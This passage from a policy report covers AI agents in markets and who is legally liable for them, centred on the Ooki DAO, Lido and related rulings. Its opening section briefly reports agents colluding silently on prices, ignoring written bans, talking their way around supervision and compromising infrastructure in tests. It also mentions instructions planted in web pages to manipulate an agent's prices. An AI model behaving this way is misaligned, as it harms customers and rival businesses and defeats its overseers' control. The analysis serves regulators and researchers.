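A small trial can easily miss a rare failure that would happen often in a large market. If an agent makes a disastrous purchase on average once in 1,000 sales, there is a 61 per cent chance that a shop with 500 sales will have none. A market with a million sales a day would have about 1,000 a day. The shop trials and simulations can therefore show that a failure is possible much more reliably than they can rule one out.

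The Cournot experiments may exaggerate the danger of silent collusion in a crowded market. With 20 firms instead of two, each firm has more to gain by competing instead of colluding, and less reason to fear that the others will single it out. The Hugging Face incident is a reason not to rely on this, because hundreds of agents cooperated there once they could communicate. However, those agents wanted the same thing, while competing firms do not.

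The experiments also leave out most effects that develop over time. In the simulated restaurant market, a business that cheated a customer never dealt with that customer again, and nobody adapted to earlier results. In a real market, some cheats would lose business through bad reviews and customers who didn't return, while others would learn which tricks worked.

Checks have worked best when agents couldn't talk their way around them. Claudius couldn't pay a supplier without asking a person, and the firms in the Cournot study couldn't argue their way out of a fine. Supervision by similar agents worked badly. At the shop, Cash approved most of Claudius's requests, and on the message board, the objectors were outnumbered. A second agent may still be useful if it runs on a different model or has a narrower job, but neither case tested that.

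Giving agents better information when they made decisions also helped more than once. Agents in the simulated market bought well from a short list of good matches, and Claudius made fewer bad sales after it could see what its stock had cost. Such information is easy to provide and doesn't restrict honest agents.

The evidence on written instructions is mixed. A ban had almost no effect in the Cournot markets, but Anthropic curbed Claudius's discounts partly by rewriting its prompts. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That test changed the instructions and the software together, so the instructions may explain only part of the difference. Written instructions seem worth having, but not as the only protection when an agent can profit by ignoring them.

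Human staff caught many of the shops' mistakes because the mistakes were easy to see, such as 120 eggs for a café without a stove. But a barista can't tell when the café's agent and a rival's have stopped competing, because each café's prices may look reasonable on their own. Someone would need figures from both businesses to find that out, and the power to act on them.

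## Legal responsibility when no company stands behind the system: the Ooki DAO case and after

A court or regulator can demand figures from rival businesses and order them to change, but it needs someone to give the order to. The Ooki DAO case is the leading US case on what happens when there is no company. It did not involve AI, but it matters to anyone who lets an AI agent vote or trade for them.

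### Why the founders gave control to a DAO

Ooki's trading service began as the product of an ordinary company, bZeroX, owned by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. The service's smart contracts let customers use borrowed money to bet on the price of one token against another. US law requires businesses that offer such bets to the public to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and check their customers' identities. bZeroX did neither, and its website advertised the lack of checks as an advantage. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, the company reported collecting about $550,000 in fees by August 2021.

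Bean and Kistner also held administrator keys that could pause trading, change the code and move customers' funds. In August 2021 they handed these keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki, and after that, token holders had to vote on any use of them. Kistner told the community that this would make the service "future-proof". If regulators demanded compliance, he said, nothing could be done because "we've given it all to the community".

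Little else changed. The service kept taking bets and charging fees, and the founders kept promoting it. Token holders voted to pay for marketing and legal costs, and later to compensate members who had lost money in a theft.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement that required bZeroX and its founders to pay $250,000. On the same day it sued the DAO for the same violations.

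### Serving papers through a chat box

A lawsuit can't proceed until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki DAO had no address or officers to deliver them to. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice on its forum. Orrick (2022), the judge in the case, accepted this as delivery on 3 October.

Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, objected. Some argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), because the token holders controlled the keys and therefore the service. He wrote that "someone must be responsible" because the exchange was operating without registration.

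The DAO had clearly received the papers, since its members discussed them on the forum and held a Snapshot poll on how to respond. As a precaution, the judge also ordered the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as token holders. They could no longer vote, but he considered holding tokens enough to make them part of the DAO for this purpose.

### Members because they voted

The CFTC called the DAO an unincorporated association, a group of people who pursue a common purpose without forming a company. In its view, anyone who voted their tokens on the DAO's decisions was a member. It also relied on a state-law doctrine that makes each member of a for-profit association liable for all its debts. Suppose a DAO owes $643,542 and one voter holds 0.01 per cent of the tokens. Her share would be about $64, but a creditor could demand the whole sum from her. She would then have to recover the rest from other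 members, many of whom she might know only by their wallet addresses.

The argument for this rule is that people who run a business together shouldn't escape its debts by not forming a company, since that would give the least formal businesses the best protection.

Mersinger (2022), a CFTC commissioner, agreed in her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions* that DAOs must obey the law, but objected to making people liable merely for voting. Under the CFTC's approach, if two people hold tokens and only one votes on an unrelated proposal, only the voter becomes liable for the DAO's violations. Even someone who voted to make the DAO obey the law would be liable, so the rule discourages the people a DAO most needs from voting. Paradigm (2022) made a similar objection in its brief to the court.

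Mersinger would have relied on the ban on aiding and abetting, which covers people who know about the wrongdoing and intentionally assist it. She thought the evidence against Bean and Kistner easily met this standard. This looks like the better rule for fines, because it depends on what people did. But a regulator would struggle to prove what a large pseudonymous voter knew.

Ordinary voters have so far faced more legal risk than actual liability. Paul Hastings' *Voter Beware* points out that the CFTC held only the founders personally liable, and did so in a negotiated settlement. The judge also doubted that the CFTC could make individual token holders pay, because it had sued the DAO and no individual controlled the DAO's treasury.

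### A judgment without a defendant

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO. The judge called this a strategic decision, but Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* argues that no individual had enough reason to pay for a defence that would benefit everyone. Anyone who came forward would also have identified themselves as a target. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, made the same point in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Both explanations could be true, since the members held a poll on how to respond and each had good reason to stay hidden. A rule that makes every member liable can therefore leave nobody willing to explain what the DAO did.

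The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the CFTC by default on 8 June 2023. Its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treats the DAO as a "person" under commodity trading law, a term that includes associations. It imposes a penalty of $214,514 for each of three violations, or $643,542 in total.

The decision is a weak precedent, although the CFTC (2023) called it precedent-setting. No defendant appeared in court, so the judge had to assume that the CFTC's factual claims were true; a DAO that defended itself might do better. The judge also cited the founders' settlement as an admission, even though they had settled without admitting or denying anything.

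It is also unclear who would pay. Neither the judgment nor the CFTC's announcement names a person or fund to provide the money, and token holders had to vote on any spending from the DAO's treasury. The CFTC had first asked for restitution as well, but the money award it finally sought was a civil penalty, which doesn't compensate customers or anyone else.

The part of the result that was easiest to enforce concerned the website. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) requires US hosting companies and domain registrars to take down Ooki's trading pages once they receive notice. Taking down the pages makes the service harder to find but doesn't remove its smart contracts from Ethereum.

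The case could therefore be judged, but the problem was only partly corrected and the ruling provided no redress. Responsibility could be traced to the founders, who had run a company under their own names, but to hardly anyone else.

### The Lido ruling

Private claimants have instead argued that a DAO is a general partnership. US law treats people who run a business together for profit as a general partnership unless they choose another legal form. They don't have to sign anything or even intend to become partners, and each can be liable for all the partnership's debts.

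Victims of a theft from Ooki's service had already sued the DAO under its earlier name, bZx. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, a California federal court let the case proceed, accepting that the DAO could be a partnership and that anyone who held its governance token at the time could be liable.

The Lido case involved investors with far more money. Lido DAO runs a service that pools people's ether and earns rewards for helping to operate Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought its governance token, lost money and sued, claiming that the DAO had sold an unregistered security. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. He let claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because they allegedly held large stakes and helped run the DAO. The first two firms had objected in the Ooki case. He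 dismissed the claims against another investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it was sufficiently involved.

Chhabria ruled only that the claims could go ahead, not that Lido was a partnership or that anyone owed Samuels money, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. Still, his approach is fairer to small holders than the one in the bZx case, because he gave weight to what an investor did as well as what it owned.

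### Who has voted when an agent votes?

These cases leave two possible tests of who is a member of a DAO. The CFTC's test depends on voting. For the purpose of serving papers, the Ooki judge thought that holding a token was enough, even if the holder had never voted or had given their vote to someone else. No court has applied either test to an AI voter, but the wording of the tests suggests the following answers.

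| Situation | Member if voting is the test | Member if holding is the test |
|---|---|---|
| A personal agent votes with its owner's tokens | Probably the owner | The owner |
| The agent abstains from every vote | Probably nobody | The owner |
| A holder delegates to a company's AI voter | Unclear: the holder, the company or both | The holder |
| A user directs votes borrowed from a DAO's treasury, as at Event Horizon | Unclear: the user voted but owned none of the tokens | Not the user |
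| An agent votes with tokens it bought using its own keys | Unclear: perhaps whoever launched it | Unclear |

Under the voting test, a token holder could become liable through a vote she never knew about. Suppose she switches on a voting agent in January and forgets about it. In March it votes on a software update, and in June a regulator sues the DAO. She could try to argue that she hadn't taken part, but she had authorised the agent to vote for her. If voting agents raise turnout from 5 to 60 per cent of holders, as their supporters hope, they could also multiply the number of people exposed to the DAO's debts by twelve.

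The secret ballots that Buterin proposed would make the voting test almost unusable, because a creditor could not show who had voted. The holding test avoids this problem, but it makes people liable even if they bought a token as an investment and never took part in governance. A test based on real influence, closer to Chhabria's reasoning, would be fairer than either. When AI agents vote, courts using this test would focus on the company whose agents control a large block of votes rather than on the hundreds of people who each filled in a questionnaire.

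### Wyoming's association for DAOs

A DAO can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a legal form. Wyoming created one for DAOs, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), under a law that took effect in July 2024. A DUNA can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members or have voted, but they remain liable for their own wrongs.

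In return, the association must have at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It can run a business and pay people reasonably for their work, but it can't distribute its profits as dividends. It doesn't have to register with the state to exist, although it can file the name of an agent to receive legal papers.

Nouns DAO, which funds creative projects, was an early adopter of the new legal form. Uniswap's members followed in 2025 and set aside about $16.5 million worth of tokens for taxes and legal costs. One cost of the form is that a legally recognised organisation can receive a tax bill.

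Organising as a DUNA would not have made Ooki's trades legal, but it would have let the DAO defend itself without exposing whoever hired the lawyer, and it would have given the CFTC a clear defendant. The main objection is that a DUNA protects its members while creditors can claim only what is in the treasury, which may be empty. Creditors of most companies face the same limit, and creditors of a pseudonymous DAO rarely collect much from its members anyway.

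The form also suits AI voters quite well, because an owner would no longer risk her savings on her agent's vote. But a DAO run by 100 agents would not satisfy the membership rule unless people or organisations were behind them, and a DAO that knows its members only as addresses may find it hard to prove that it has 100 members.

### Who answers for what an agent does

Most AI agents have an identifiable user, and existing law usually holds that user to the contracts the agent makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, recognises contracts between "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. The law treats an electronic agent as a tool. Unlike a human agent, it can't be personally liable for exceeding its authority, so the loss falls on its user or on the other party.

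Companies have had little success in blaming the software. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under a California law in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously, although they can still argue that it didn't cause the harm at all.

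Contract law is harder to apply when a software agent makes a strange bargain. Because of a fault at the exchange Quoine, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the other side sued. A party that makes a mistake can escape some contracts if the other party knew about the mistake, but programs don't know anything. Singapore's highest court therefore looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and ruled against Quoine in 2020.

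That method suits a program that follows fixed rules. The developer of a language model can't foresee most of the bargains it will make, so her state of mind may reveal very little. A model law that the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 takes a more useful approach, generally attributing an automated system's acts to the person who uses it. It also offers countries an optional rule that prevents the other party from relying on an act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Under such a rule, a supplier that sold Claudius tungsten cubes at a normal price could enforce the sale, but someone who had planted instructions in a web page to get a ridiculous price could not.

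None of this helps someone who has no contract with the user. They would usually have to prove that somebody was careless, which is difficult when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did.

### Product liability and its limits

Product liability avoids some of that difficulty, because the victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. US law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

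The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that go on the market after that date. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. Manufacturers can also be liable for faults that arise later from updates or machine learning under their control.

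The directive will do little for most losses in DAOs and agent markets, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. Someone run over by a delivery robot because of a faulty agent can claim, but the directive doesn't apply when the agent casts a vote that wastes a treasury or pays the wrong supplier.

It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers who publish code and earn nothing from it. But a company that builds the same code into a commercial product is liable for the whole product, including the free part. Publishing the source code therefore doesn't protect a business that charges fees for its agent.

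Ownerless software is the hardest case. If a business sold the agent before giving up its keys, it can still be liable for defects that existed at the time, but probably not for changes it could no longer control. If volunteers released the agent for free, there may be no one to sue. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover from anyone, but doesn't require them to.

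In November 2024 a US federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers when it imposed sanctions on certain smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. Because nobody could alter or control those contracts, the court held that they were nobody's property. Ooki's token holders, by contrast, lost partly because they had kept the keys that controlled their system. Developers could conclude that destroying such keys is legally safer, although doing so also removes the simplest way to correct the system.

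### Registering agents

One response is to require every agent that trades or votes to have a named principal on a public or confidential register, much as cars have registered keepers. Victims would know whom to sue, and marketplaces could refuse unregistered agents. The technical identifiers described earlier could carry the registration, though they don't provide it. Xia and colleagues describe a draft standard, ERC-8126, under which agents register themselves and receive a risk score from 0 to 100, which may help buyers choose an agent but doesn't identify anyone for victims to sue.

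Dishonest operators won't register, and anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model, so a duty to register would mostly burden people who were already easy to find. This objection is weaker where agents need something that regulated firms control, such as a card payment or an exchange that converts tokens into dollars. Those firms could demand a registration number, as banks demand identification. To limit the loss of privacy, lawmakers could require registration only above some level of spending or risk.

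### Compulsory insurance

Identifying a liable person is of little use if that person has no money. Compulsory insurance would deal with this, and the European Parliament proposed it in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability, and in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that proposal.

Insurance is much cheaper than a bond when losses are rare and independent. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss, full bonds would tie up $100 million. An insurer would expect five losses a year, totalling $500,000, and could charge each owner $500 a year plus its costs.

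But if all 1,000 agents run on one model, a single fault could make them fail together and cost $100 million, against $500,000 in premiums. This danger of shared errors, which also affects AI voters, is the best argument against relying on insurance alone. Compulsory insurance would also in effect ban the agents if nobody would sell it, and insurers are already cautious. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

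### Liability for those who deploy or profit

A simpler proposal is to make whoever deploys an agent, or earns money from it, pay for the harm it does. These people can choose a safer model, set a lower cap or decide not to use an agent, and it seems fair that those who profit should also bear the losses. The rule would cover founders such as Bean and Kistner even after they had given away their keys, as long as they kept promoting the service or collecting income from it.

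Its weak point is deciding who profits. A company that charges 1 per cent of every trade clearly does, but in a sense a person who holds $50 of the token does too. If the rule covers both, it brings back the problem Mersinger described. Strict liability could also discourage developers from publishing useful code. An exemption for non-commercial software, like the EU's, could protect those developers, and applying the rule only above a minimum share of income or control would protect small holders. Someone who launches an agent, gives up all income from it and stays anonymous would still escape liability.

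### Making the agent a legal person

Limited legal personality is meant for that last case. The law already lets companies own property and be sued, although they have no feelings or bodies, and it could treat an agent with its own wallet the same way without giving it the vote or any other human right. A victim could then sue the agent itself and claim the money in its wallet.

Legal personality would let a court name an AI agent as a defendant, but it would not give the court access to the agent's assets. If only the agent can sign payments, a judgment against it would meet the same obstacle as the one against Ooki DAO, and officials would need cooperation from an exchange or a stablecoin issuer that can freeze tokens. Courts can also proceed against property without treating it as a person, as they do with ships and suspected proceeds of crime.

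The more serious danger is that people would use such agents to shield themselves from liability. An owner could give an agent $1,000, collect its profits every evening and leave its victims to share $1,000 if it caused a loss of $1 million. Lawmakers could require the agent to carry enough capital or insurance, but that requirement would then be mainly what protected victims, and lawmakers could impose it on the owner without creating a new kind of legal person.

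Legislators have mostly moved against legal personality for AI systems. The European Parliament suggested studying "electronic persons" in 2017, but by 2020 it saw no need for it. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property or managing companies, and make their owners or users responsible for harm.

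Such bans may not stop an agent from running a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must do whatever a program decides, and then leave. The program would then control a company that is a legal person. Wyoming's 2021 law on DAO companies allowed management by algorithm, although it required the smart contracts to be open to later changes. To prevent this, a state would have to require each company to keep at least one identifiable person with the power to overrule the program, and hold that person responsible for failing to use that power.
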